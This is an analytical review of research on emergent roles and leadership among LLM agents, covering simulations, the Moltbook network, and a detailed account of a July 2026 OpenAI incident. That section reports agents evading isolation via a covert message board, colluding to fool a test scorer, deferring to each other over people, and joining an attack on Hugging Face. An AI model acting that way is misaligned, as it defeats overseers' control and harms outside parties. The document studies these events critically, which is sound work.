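The Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described rural society as circles of obligation around each person, strongest towards close family and weaker further out. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would develop a similar order without being told to. They simulated two families of six agents and six agents with no family for 30 rounds. Each agent needed three goods, and its satisfaction depended on the one it was shortest of.

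Each agent rates its closeness to every other from 1 to 5. At the start of a round, the program links pairs of agents at random, with closer pairs more likely to be linked. On average, a pair with a mean rating of 5 has a 55% chance of being linked, and a pair with a mean rating of 1 has a 15% chance. The program then divides the linked agents into communities. Members of a community make speeches and may propose how others should divide their labour, but each agent decides for itself. The community pools what it produces and shares it out according to members' preferences. Finally, every agent judges how the others behaved and updates its ratings.

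Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' actions then matched the labour plans it had proposed to them. An agent that proposed nothing to others had an authority of zero. They found that authority remained unequal over time, and that agents that made more proposals had more of it. When all agents had the same skills, an increase of one standard deviation in proposals was associated with an increase of 0.82 standard deviations in authority. The complexity of an agent's speeches made no significant difference to its authority.

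Much of this relationship may come from the definition, because an agent can't score above zero without proposing something. A close match also doesn't show that another agent followed the proposal. If an agent has grown grain for ten rounds and another tells it to keep growing grain, the second agent gains authority for a correct prediction. To test for influence, researchers could withhold some proposals at random and check whether the intended recipients behave differently.

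The evidence for a lasting division of labour has a similar problem. Ji and colleagues use a lock-in score, which they describe as the cosine similarity between an agent's division of labour and its skills. It reached 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills and 0.985 when each group was better at producing a different good. But an agent that is equally good at everything and divides its time equally would score a perfect 1 without specialising. The high scores show that agents do what they are good at, which becomes more likely over time because agents get better at the work they do.

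To see what produced the social order, Ji and colleagues removed the steps in which agents assess others' emotions, morals and closeness. With equal skills, the results were:

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3: full | DeepSeek-V3: steps removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: full | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in score | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Proposals made to others | 44% | 14% | 66.2% | 62.4% |
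| Average authority | 0.186 | 0.056 | 0.382 | 0.234 |

Lock-in hardly changed, so it didn't depend on these social steps. With DeepSeek, authority fell by 70%, but agents also made far fewer proposals to one another, which would lower authority automatically. The Gemini result is stronger evidence, since agents made nearly as many proposals and authority still fell by 39%. The paper lists a third model, GPT-4o-mini, but its figures for all these measures are identical to DeepSeek's. This looks like an error, so the GPT-4o-mini figures shouldn't count as a replication.

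The study also reports a centre and a periphery based on family. When agents had equal skills, only 6.9% of proposals went from one family to the other. If agents had chosen whom to address at random, the share would have been about 24% of proposals made to others. However, the designers had specified the families, the starting levels of closeness and a "kinship protection floor", and closeness determined who was likely to share a community. The setup therefore made contact between relatives more likely from the start.

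Agents with higher standing among others tended to have more authority, mainly if they belonged to a family, but this pattern disappeared when the analysis controlled for the number of proposals each agent made. It was also absent when the groups had different skills. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a society based on kinship to one based on mutual need.

With equal skills, only one of the two families outscored the unaffiliated agents. The first family earned an average satisfaction score of 51.0, compared with 42.4 for the second family and 42.9 for the unaffiliated agents. The two families had the same skills and size, so family membership can't explain why only one did well. The first family also led when skills differed, but the two conditions used matching random seeds, so the same lucky starting preferences could have helped it both times. Swapping the families' names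 and preferences would show whether the advantage follows the name or the preferences.

### Coordination through things agents build

Agents that seldom talk can coordinate through notes and tools. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Termites, for example, add to a mound in response to what other termites have already built. In *MusicSwarm* (Buehler, 2025), identical models composed music by leaving harmonic and rhythmic cues for one another. Each agent worked on its own bar, so their positions differed from the start.

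Pal, Wang and Buehler applied the idea to a whole society in SwarmWorld, released in August 2026. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), an entry in a glossary of emerging technology, hundreds of initially identical agents share a world of materials, where they design devices and write programs to control them. The researchers then remove the agents and use a simulator to test whether the devices work under disturbances the agents had not seen. What the agents wrote about a device does not affect whether it succeeds.

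The agents differentiated into explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators. They usually began reusing technology after observing a device in the world rather than hearing about it from another agent. They could also inherit a device's control program and run it again, so knowledge could spread without one agent teaching another.

Agents switched roles as the society's technology matured. We would expect this if agents respond to the work that needs doing, as in threshold models of insect behavior. The switching also means some roles may be temporary functions. The coordinators are the most interesting group here, but the label alone doesn't establish that they led. In a society that works mostly through objects, an agent could coordinate others by leaving a half-built device where they will find it, without anyone following its instructions.

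Pal and colleagues compared these societies with the best of many separate attempts by isolated agents. The societies produced a wider and more resilient range of technologies, but the isolated agents remained competitive at producing the single strongest device. Working together therefore seems to help most when a society needs a variety of working technologies.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a smaller group of four agents that had to reach the game's final area and defeat the dragon there. Their instructions let them decide how to share the work and didn't mention roles. One gathered food and supplies, another made tools and located the stronghold, a third lit the portal to the final area, and the fourth helped build shelters and struck the final blow.

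The supplier, named gyldenia, also had the clearest influence on the others' work. Nineteen minutes into the game, it warned them about a quirk in the software for crafting objects and explained how to avoid it. A small program containing the fix later appeared in 655 programs written by all four agents. This influence didn't require authority, because the others could reuse the fix without deferring to gyldenia.

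Gyldenia later destroyed six of the ten crystals that protect the dragon, so its job changed during the game. One successful game also can't show whether an agent would take the same job again.

### Elected leaders and a shared resource

In a shared-resource dilemma, everyone benefits if the group uses a resource sparingly, but each member gains by taking more. Suppose a lake holds 100 fish and the number left after fishing doubles each season, up to 100. Ten agents can each take five fish every season indefinitely. If each takes eight, 20 fish remain, and they recover to only 40.

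*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leaders help agents avoid depleting a shared resource. In each cycle, four candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, and the candidate with the most votes became leader. All the agents then chose privately how much to take. Afterward, the leader reported on the harvest and opened a discussion. The resource regrew by a random factor between one and three, and the simulation ended if too little remained.

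Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6% and social welfare, measured as the group's total harvest, by 55.4%. If both figures describe the same runs, groups with elected leaders lasted about 2.29 times as long and harvested 1.55 times as much, so they benefited from taking roughly a third less per cycle, which kept the resource alive.

How much of this benefit required a leader is less clear. Elections also gave groups a written policy, and only the leader saw how much each agent had actually taken. A group might do just as well if a program posted the same policy and statistics. The researchers compared elected leaders, fixed leaders and no leader. This comparison helps separate the effect of an election from the effect of having someone in charge, but it doesn't separate the effect of having a leader from the effect of the information.

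The designers decided which agents could lead and how selfish each candidate was. Voters, who had neutral personas, most often chose candidates whose personas favoured the group's good. These leaders appealed more to norms and emotion, while self-interested ones tended to use logical-sounding arguments. Faulkner and colleagues also cite Port of Mars, an earlier simulation in which less altruistic leaders were generally better at keeping a colony alive, possibly because they pressured others into contributing. The best kind of leader may therefore depend on whether the group needs its members to show restraint or to contribute.

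The agents had clear preferences about whom to elect, but social influence remained widely spread among them, and winning an election didn't make an agent the main influence on discussion. The office of leader was built into the experiment, and the agents chose only who held it.

### Moltbook, a public network of agents

Moltbook is a social network for agents that resembles Reddit. It launched in late January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post, comment and upvote in forums called submolts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and calls Moltbook the largest public society of its kind. Unlike the simulations, it has no single experimenter. Many people set up the agents, and their instructions vary.

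Attention on the site was very unequal. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

The figures for posts and for agents measure different kinds of inequality. Suppose 100 agents each write ten posts, and each agent has one post with 50 upvotes and nine with none. The top 10% of posts then have all the upvotes, although every agent received the same number. Inequality among posts could arise because many agents each had a few lucky posts. Only inequality among agents suggests that some are more prominent than others.

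*Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that agents that joined early accumulated a disproportionate share of attention. The site displays upvote counts and lists of popular posts, so attention can attract more attention. The study suggests that agents can respond to these signals so quickly that attention accumulates in days rather than months.

A ranking by total attention doesn't establish that any agent kept its influence. Total attention can only grow, and early accounts have had more time to collect it, so they may stay near the top long after other agents have stopped responding to them. A better test would compare the replies that old and new accounts receive for posts written in the same week, and check whether the same agents stay on top from week to week.

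Much of the attention among agents on Moltbook was one-way. *Let There Be Claws* found that agents mostly commented on posts without exchanging replies, and that they differed strongly in how they commented. *Structural Divergence* similarly describes a few prolific broadcasters. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examines whether posting there is social or an "as-if performance" by looking for agents that reply to each other repeatedly and for conversations that continue beyond a first response to a popular post. An agent that receives thousands of one-off comments may be famous, but to be a leader it would also need other agents to act on what it posts.

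It is also hard to tell whether the records show the influence of agents or of people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats Moltbook as having no human users, since only agents can take part in discussions. But people set these agents up and can write their personas or tell them what to say, and the agents often post about "my human". *Form Without Function* (2026) cites an investigation by the security company Wiz that called Moltbook a social network "Any Human Can Control". Wiz found an exposed database containing millions of API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to a service. Someone with an agent's key might be able to post as that agent.

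People could therefore be behind some of the most popular accounts, and researchers can't tell how many from posts and replies alone. Someone who runs many accounts could also make one look like a leader by having the accounts upvote one another. *Let There Be Claws* found repeated templates and other signs of automation, which could come from such a campaign or from many separate agents running on the same few models. To separate human direction from the agents' own behaviour, researchers would need the agents' prompts and logs, or would have to run a group of accounts themselves.

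### Are these roles replayed scripts?

The main objection to all these results is that the agents may be reproducing social patterns from their training text. That text includes descriptions of villages with elders, families that distrust each other, elections, and forums where newcomers defer to popular accounts. If a prompt describes such a setting, the model can continue the story. The roles would then tell us what the model learned about human societies but little about what happens when agents interact.

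Several details fit this objection. TerraLingua's notes about command hubs and freedom read much like political fiction, and its guide to jobs repeats standard ideas about personality. *Let There Be Claws* names training text as a likely reason for Moltbook's hierarchy. Ji and colleagues argue that their results don't simply come from training that makes models agreeable, because members of one family tended to exclude the other. This is evidence against trained agreeableness, but stories about rival clans are full of exclusion, so the agents could still be following a script. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the influence of training data.

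Agents don't always need personas to become different from one another. In TerraLingua, agents specialised a great deal in every version, including one without personality traits, except the one where they couldn't read notes. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three agents only a minimal prompt, a way to send messages, and a shared text store whose contents gradually decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns, yet in multiple runs with different combinations of models they still developed assigned jobs, rules for coordination and even myths.

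These agents had no private memory, so their roles probably persisted through the messages and the store. An agent that reads "agent 2 maintains the archive" at the start of every turn has received an instruction, even though another agent wrote it. Jones and Hauert's experiment therefore rules out detailed personas as the source of these roles, but not training text, which contains many descriptions of archivists.

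Differences that look like roles can also appear without a group. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each lived alone on identical copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. Every hour, the program cleared the agent's session and restored the island, but the agent kept its notes and programs. The agents still took up such diverse activities that someone who combined their records could easily mistake them for a society with a division of labour.

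However, inequality can arise even among agents that have learned nothing about social hierarchy. In Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation without language models, agents followed identical rules for gathering a resource but still ended up in social strata. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) cites it as an example of differences arising among initially uniform units. On Moltbook, visible upvote counts could produce a steep hierarchy even if agents had never read about popularity, as long as they were more likely to see posts that already had upvotes.

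A role can also affect a group regardless of where it came from. If agents learned from stories to obey whoever announces a plan, the agent that announces one will still direct their work. A new account on Moltbook will struggle to get attention whether the other accounts are imitating human forums or responding to the site's rankings. Someone who only wants to predict what a particular group will do tomorrow may not need to know where its roles came from.

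Where the roles come from matters more for predicting what happens when conditions change. Agents that adapt to their situation should change roles when their old ones are no longer rewarded, while agents that follow a script may keep theirs. The source of the roles also affects how far the results apply to people. If a model was trained on descriptions of Fei's rural society, a similar order among its copies is weak evidence that the order arises from general social mechanisms.

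### How to tell a script from a response

Researchers could test whether agents take their roles from the setting or from the incentives by changing only the incentives. The theory of Amir and colleagues describes tasks in which specialisation raises the reward and tasks in which it can't. A simulated village could have the same farmers, builders and prompts in both cases, but different production rules. If agents specialise equally in both, the village setting probably supplies the roles, but if they specialise only when it raises the reward, they are responding to the incentives. The test would need to run for many rounds, because even an adaptive agent may begin with a familiar role.

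The opposite approach is to change the framing and keep the incentives the same. Ji and colleagues' families could be renamed "set K" and "set L", with the same links and starting levels of closeness but no mention of kinship. If agents still concentrate their proposals within each set, the network is enough to produce the pattern, whereas if the pattern disappears, it was due to the word "family". Meaningless labels aren't a fully neutral control, since Soffer and colleagues found that models discounted peers even when they differed only by a colour.

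Unfamiliar social forms would be a harder test of whether agents are replaying scripts from their training text. Suppose authority passes every five rounds to whichever agent has spoken least, and only agents without any food may propose how to divide it. Few stories describe such a society, so if agents understood the rules and developed stable ways of working within them, it would be hard to say they were replaying a script. If they drifted back towards a mayor or a council of elders, the training text would be a likely cause.

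Removing personas is easier, and both TerraLingua and *Is this machine playing?* include versions without them. The most useful comparison would test agents with and without personas, both alone and in groups. Roles that appear only in groups, whether or not the agents have personas, would be the most likely to result from interaction.

In societies that coordinate through shared text, researchers could test whether the text maintains the agents' roles by editing it. In Jones and Hauert's system, they could swap two agents' names wherever the shared store describes who does what. If the agents then swap jobs, the written record maintains the roles.

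The operator of a site like Moltbook could test what draws agents' attention by giving a few upvotes to randomly chosen new posts and hiding the vote counts on some posts. If the early upvotes bring lasting attention only where agents can see the counts, the visible counts are helping to create the hierarchy. If posts in a confident, familiar style do equally well without visible counts, agents are probably responding to the writing. Repeating the experiment with accounts that the researchers run would rule out people choosing what to upvote.

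## The coordinators in the July 2026 OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI began taking orders from other agents that nobody had put in charge. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and tried to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The main account of how the agents organised is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. It is based on over 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

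Each agent had one task from the ExploitGym test and a budget that limited how long it could run. Many of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with different tasks therefore shared an interest in fooling the scorer, the program that marks the answers.

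### A founder and a successor

On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas where other agents could see it. It later named itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 doesn't seem to have intended to lead anyone, and apparently thought the others had discovered messaging on their own. The board's popularity may also have been partly luck, since agents had started another board about five hours earlier that never became as popular.

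About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task found the board. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where the bracketed text replaces part of the name that OpenAI redacted. It had far more of its budget left than the founder did, and it asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that PHASEONE[big] could take over the research, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. Wijk and colleagues describe PHASEONE[big] as the founder's designated successor, and PHASEONE[big] called the founder its predecessor.

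These two agents took on different roles because they arrived at different times and had different budgets. No person chose the successor, but the budgets OpenAI set favoured some agents over others. The founder could pass on its notes, but it had no authority over the board. PHASEONE[big] gained that authority by assigning work.

### How far one agent's assignments reached

After reading the notes, PHASEONE[big] reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." It also noticed that many agents were duplicating one another's work, as copies of a model often do. In one early message, it listed the parts of a problem it would take, suggested other parts for a second agent, and asked that agent to avoid duplication. By early afternoon on July 9, it had sent 31 assignments, and it eventually sent hundreds.

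Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and about 10% across all its active periods. Even 5% is well above an equal share, which would have been 1.3% if only the 76 agents that posted in the board's first six hours had given assignments.

Agents that accepted assignments from PHASEONE[big] often split them up and passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be between about 15% and 50%.

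The figure doesn't mean that PHASEONE[big] directed 30% of the work. If one agent directly sent 10% of all assignments and recipients were chosen at random, an agent that received four assignments would have a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of getting at least one from that sender. The sender's reach grows further when recipients pass work down. If it sent 10 of 100 assignments and each recipient turned its assignment into two more, 30 of the 100 would trace back to it. The investigators did not estimate how often agents did what PHASEONE[big] asked.

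### Recruiters, lanes and owners

Some of the board's projects needed experiments that could ruin an agent's chance of passing its own task. PHASEONE[big] often made a long-running agent a recruiter, whose job was to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

One such project, which tried to learn how the scorer worked, began without PHASEONE[big]. An agent called 49903 proposed it on July 9, and several agents that were about to finish tried it. Interest then faded until PHASEONE[big] made the project a priority and gave it a series of new owners, who were to recruit more volunteers. None of the attempts on July 10 seems to have succeeded. Early on July 11, a recruit obtained a small piece of information about the scorer with help from several other agents. In this case, a coordinator changed what the agents did by reviving work that had largely stopped.

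An agent's remaining budget seems to have strongly affected its place in this organisation. Agents with a lot left could follow a project for days, remember what others had tried and assign work, while those with little left were asked to take the risks. This resembles the prior attribute explanation of rank in animals. But budget didn't strictly determine an agent's role, since recruiters also persuaded an agent with a very large budget to volunteer.

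Agents called their lines of work "lanes". In the attack on Hugging Face, coordinators assigned many agents to particular lanes, but others chose their own. One newcomer read the board, realised it had found a large group of agents, and considered joining a lane that already had a name. OpenAI reports that agents divided the labour without human direction, with some concentrating on technical problems and others on communication or coordination. The investigators did not measure how long agents stayed in their lanes, so it is unclear how many were lasting specialisations.

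An owner was the agent responsible for a project or a shared file, but naming one didn't guarantee progress. PHASEONE[big] assigned an agent called US58 to find out why the agents' computers sometimes restarted, and US58 tried many approaches with little success. Another agent, NEWSIG, later built a working system for monitoring the restarts.

### Holds, vetoes and stops

Hundreds of agents used the same files and tools, so one agent could easily undo another's work. The agents developed short commands to prevent this. HOLD was a request to wait, VETO blocked a proposal, STOP was an order to end current work, and GO gave permission to proceed.

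These rules worked well in one case. A team had a shared file that only its owner, agent B, was supposed to change. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to restore it, asking in its reasoning, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It looked at how long a teammate had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody vetoed the plan. B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and said it would hold off on making changes itself.

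In another case, an agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. No veto came in time, and the agent took the silence as permission. It followed the wording of the rule but removed the protection the rule was meant to provide.

Agents could also ignore a command. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause. A command worked only if other agents read it in time and chose to comply, which many did.

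Some conventions spread without any coordinator ordering them. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a different agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created its own and told others how to use it. Two agents with closely related names began exchanging messages this way, and the practice spread to other agents. One of them looked at a new mailbox seven minutes after it was created and copied the arrangement. An agent could therefore change how the group worked by setting an example, without directing anyone.

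### Why agents obeyed

An agent called KAM1196A agreed to a risky experiment, reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." This is fairly pure deference, because the stated reason concerns who wanted the experiment rather than whether it was a good idea. Later, KAM1196A tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to "please honor commit", arguing that its own score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but after weighing the benefit to the group, it decided to go ahead with the experiment. The investigators did not confirm that it did.

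By then KAM1196A had not only received an order but also made a promise, heard an argument about fairness, and come to believe that it had little to lose. The agent with a very large budget gave in for a similar reason, after others urged it to sacrifice itself and it concluded that its prospects were probably near zero. These agents were partly deferring and partly responding to arguments, and their written reasoning can't show how much each influence mattered.

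Agents sometimes resisted pressure to take risks, and the group sometimes discouraged risky plans. Agent 49903, which had proposed the scorer experiments, cancelled its own version because it judged the risk to its task too high. Another agent wanted to email a real researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan as manipulation of a person outside the test, and the other agent complied, even though no person had given 38148c the right to decide. The project as a whole was still unauthorised, and 38148c's own discoveries had made the attack on Hugging Face possible.

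Agents also followed orders from those that seemed to be in charge of a particular step. On July 11, an agent called JAN183411 made a technical breakthrough in the attack and asked the others to hold while it prepared the next step. One of them reasoned, "Need respect JAN hold," and planned to wait for a GO or ask permission. OpenAI describes a different exchange in which an agent paused because it recognised that an action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline.

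No agent could change another's goals or training. The coordinators' authority came from information, reputation and their peers' general willingness to help, and perhaps from habits learned in training. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents, and thinks the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. One of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain why agents accepted assignments from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running the research model had been trained while an earlier unauthorised board existed.

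The tendency to coordinate may therefore have been partly in place before the founder posted its first message. An agent's reasoning from June 26, on a board that OpenAI later wiped, seems to describe another agent as coordinating. No one had assigned PHASEONE[big] its role, but the agents may not have invented the practice of leading and following.

Some agents treated the board, rather than people, as the authority to consult. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed. The investigators searched the transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, but none in which it did. Some agents reported their concerns to the board instead.

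### Signed orders

Anyone could post under any name, so an agent that obeyed a HOLD or a GO could not be sure who had sent it. On the morning of July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action. CDA23, an important coordinator that day, responded with a policy requiring a digital signature on future GO orders. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

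By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted public keys and sent 429 signed messages. CDA23 sent the most, with 90 messages (21%). At least one agent carried out a signed request without checking the signature.

Signing matters to authority because an agent must be able to recognise a particular coordinator in order to defer to it, as with the pecking orders that Rachum and colleagues studied. But the agents on the board chose their own names and posted their own keys, so a valid signature showed only that a message came from the same agent as earlier ones, not that the agent had any right to give orders.

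### New coordinators and a sudden exit

PHASEONE[big] did not remain the main source of direction. The attack on Hugging Face brought other agents to prominence, and more appeared after most of those had gone:

| Agent | When it became prominent | What probably gave it influence |
|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | July 8 | Started the board |
| PHASEONE[big] | July 9 | Had a large budget and the founder's notes, and gave out work |
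| MARB051 | Morning of July 11 | Announced the new opportunity and set up a place to organise the attack |
| JAN183411 | Afternoon of July 11 | Made a breakthrough that others wanted to build on |
| CDA23 | July 13 | Coordinated the remaining agents and introduced signed orders |

The agent LILY also assigned other agents to lanes during the attack. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments, mainly to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own task. The agents it assigned found none, and it seemed to lose interest. Its transcript ends soon afterwards.

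At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at once. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and it identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators. All eleven had stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that something outside the group stopped the agents before their budgets ran out.

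Activity then fell sharply, but this does not by itself show that the group depended on its leaders, because many ordinary members disappeared at the same time. If 300 of 500 equally active agents stopped, including all eleven coordinators, traffic would fall by 60% even if the other 200 worked as before. The attack had also produced little that helped the agents fool the scorer, so those that remained had less reason to continue. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

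A fairer comparison would check whether each surviving agent did less, repeated more of the others' work or waited for instructions that never came. Even that would not fully separate the effect of losing leaders from the effect of losing so many helpers. CDA23's prominence on July 13 suggests that the group could find new coordinators within about a day and a half, although by then it was much smaller and had partly turned to other targets.

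### Limits of the investigation

This was a single incident, so there is no way to know whether another group with the same budgets and tasks would have produced a PHASEONE[big]. The investigators could not run the experiment again because OpenAI had shut down the main model and restricted access to it. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine and could redact their report, though the investigators state that the report marks every removal important to their conclusions.

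The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not read most of the transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller participant in the incident. The model made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have made their coordination look more impressive than it was. The shares of assignments are especially uncertain because they compare counts based on two different definitions of an assignment. The investigators also searched for team structures but didn't have time to use much of the resulting analysis.

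One of their mistakes shows how hard it can be to spot a leader in such records. At first they thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large project. They did not learn that it was an agent's name until their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts.

It is also unclear how much the coordination helped the agents. Some experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone, because their results came only after the volunteer's own run had ended. But by July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped toward that goal and how much was a distraction.

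The goal rested on a mistake. Within hours of the board's creation, the agents had answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted, but they didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, as a published description of the test suggested. OpenAI had not included that check. PHASEONE[big] took the belief from the founder's notes and organised hundreds of agents around it. The group's structure helped it work on the wrong problem but did not lead it to discover the error.

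### One leader or many coordinators

Press coverage featured PHASEONE[big] prominently. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) called it the "one lead agent" and said it coordinated the agents' efforts to hide their cheating from the scorer. That description fits the period from July 9 until the attack fairly well. PHASEONE[big] set priorities, chose owners and recruiters, and revived at least one stalled project. It also assigned agents to explore three broad approaches to fooling the scorer, and these approaches accounted for most of the board's activity during this time.

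However, many agents were pursuing those approaches before it assigned them. Even on July 9, other agents sent about 80% of all assignments. Whether a 10% share makes an agent the leader also depends on the other agents' shares. It would stand out if no other agent sent more than 1%, but not if nine others each sent 10%.

The attack on Hugging Face fits the single-leader description poorly. The founder had suggested looking there, 38148c made the first discoveries, MARB051 organised some of the early work, and JAN183411 became a central coordinator later that day. GPT-5.6 Sol found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour in their reasoning, while 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. News of an opportunity seems to have drawn in more agents than orders did. But these agents joined before JAN183411's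 breakthrough, so their reasons for joining are weak evidence of how much direction they accepted afterwards.

The board's traffic also suggests that agents influenced one another mostly by sharing what they knew. Between July 7 and 13, agents posted about 37,400 messages sharing information or ideas and 19,300 asking questions or making requests, but only 3,800 that were classed as plans, assignments, holds or similar commands. The classification relied mainly on each message's opening words, so it probably missed some orders. A few commands can also have a large effect, as JAN183411's hold did.

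OpenAI describes the agents as a "complex and amorphous collective", which fits the shifting membership and the conflicts but conveys little of the group's structure. Michael Morris, who studies how groups form norms and trust, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026) that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours and nobody leads. A tribe has shared norms, members that others look up to, and lasting institutions. The copied mailboxes, the appeals to keep a promise and the signed orders all support the comparison to a tribe.

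Morris also claims that these behaviours emerged spontaneously in the same steps as human culture, but the evidence does not show this. The models had learned from human text and from training with other agents, so they did not have to discover promises, vetoes or delegation for themselves. The norms were also unreliable, and most lasted only a few days.

Overall, the record fits a group with many coordinators better than one with a single leader. PHASEONE[big] was a de facto leader for part of the group, because several agents demonstrably took up the work it gave them, and for two days it was probably the most important coordinator. Its influence faded while the group was at its most active. If PHASEONE[big] had stopped on July 10, some of the projects it staffed might have stalled, but the attack would probably still have gone ahead under other coordinators.

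## How to detect roles and leaders in a group's records

Finding a role or a leader in a group's records takes five steps: identify the agents, classify what each one did, measure how they differ, measure how they influence one another, and check whether chance or the setup could have produced the same pattern. Mistakes in the early steps affect the later ones. For example, if one agent posts under two names, its orders may look like the work of two minor coordinators.

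### Identifying agents and classifying their messages

The name on a message doesn't prove who wrote it, especially where agents can post under any name. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol search the agents' transcripts for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages on the message board. It found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for nearly all the rest.

Each message then needs a label, such as question, report or order. Simple text rules are quick but unreliable. The investigators' rule for finding messages addressed to a particular agent probably missed many. Another rule looked for automatic alerts that agents had set up to reveal when the scorer was running. It produced 351 matches, but the investigators expect that most were false positives.

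Language models can classify messages by meaning. Researchers usually measure how well two coders agree with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of messages on which they agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders each label 10% of messages as orders. By chance they would agree on 82% (0.1² + 0.9²). If they actually agree on 95%, κ is 0.13/0.18, or 0.72.

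El Kandoussi's two models reached an agreement of 0.71 on the leadership flag. But a human check of another flag, which marks agents covering for a missing agent, showed that the models had wrongly applied it to messages that only addressed the whole group. Two models can agree because they make the same mistake, so some human checking is still necessary.

Models also label records more accurately when they can investigate what happened. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a model that could run code and tests classified the causes of failed software tasks with a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's own failures to a faulty task. A model labeling orders should likewise see what the recipient did next, since an ignored order and a followed one can have the same wording.

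### Measuring how agents differ

An agent's behaviour profile is the share of its messages that falls into each category. Suppose 80% of one agent's messages share information and 20% give orders, while 20% of another agent's messages share information and 80% give orders. The cosine similarity between the two profiles, the measure El Kandoussi used, is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.47.

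Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each profile with the average of the two, *M*:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*ₖ log₂(*P*ₖ/*M*ₖ) + ½ Σ *Q*ₖ log₂(*Q*ₖ/*M*ₖ).

Here *M* is 50% information and 50% orders, and the divergence is 0.28 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with nothing in common.

Both measures can miss a coordinator that gives few orders. If one agent gives orders in 5% of its messages and another never does, their cosine similarity is 0.999 and their divergence only 0.025 bits. Yet those few orders might determine what everyone works on, so they are worth counting separately.

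Short records make similar agents look different. Two agents that each send ten messages, and are equally likely to use any of four categories, would still differ by about 0.1 bits on average. Riedl warns that this upward bias in information measures grows with more categories and fewer rounds.

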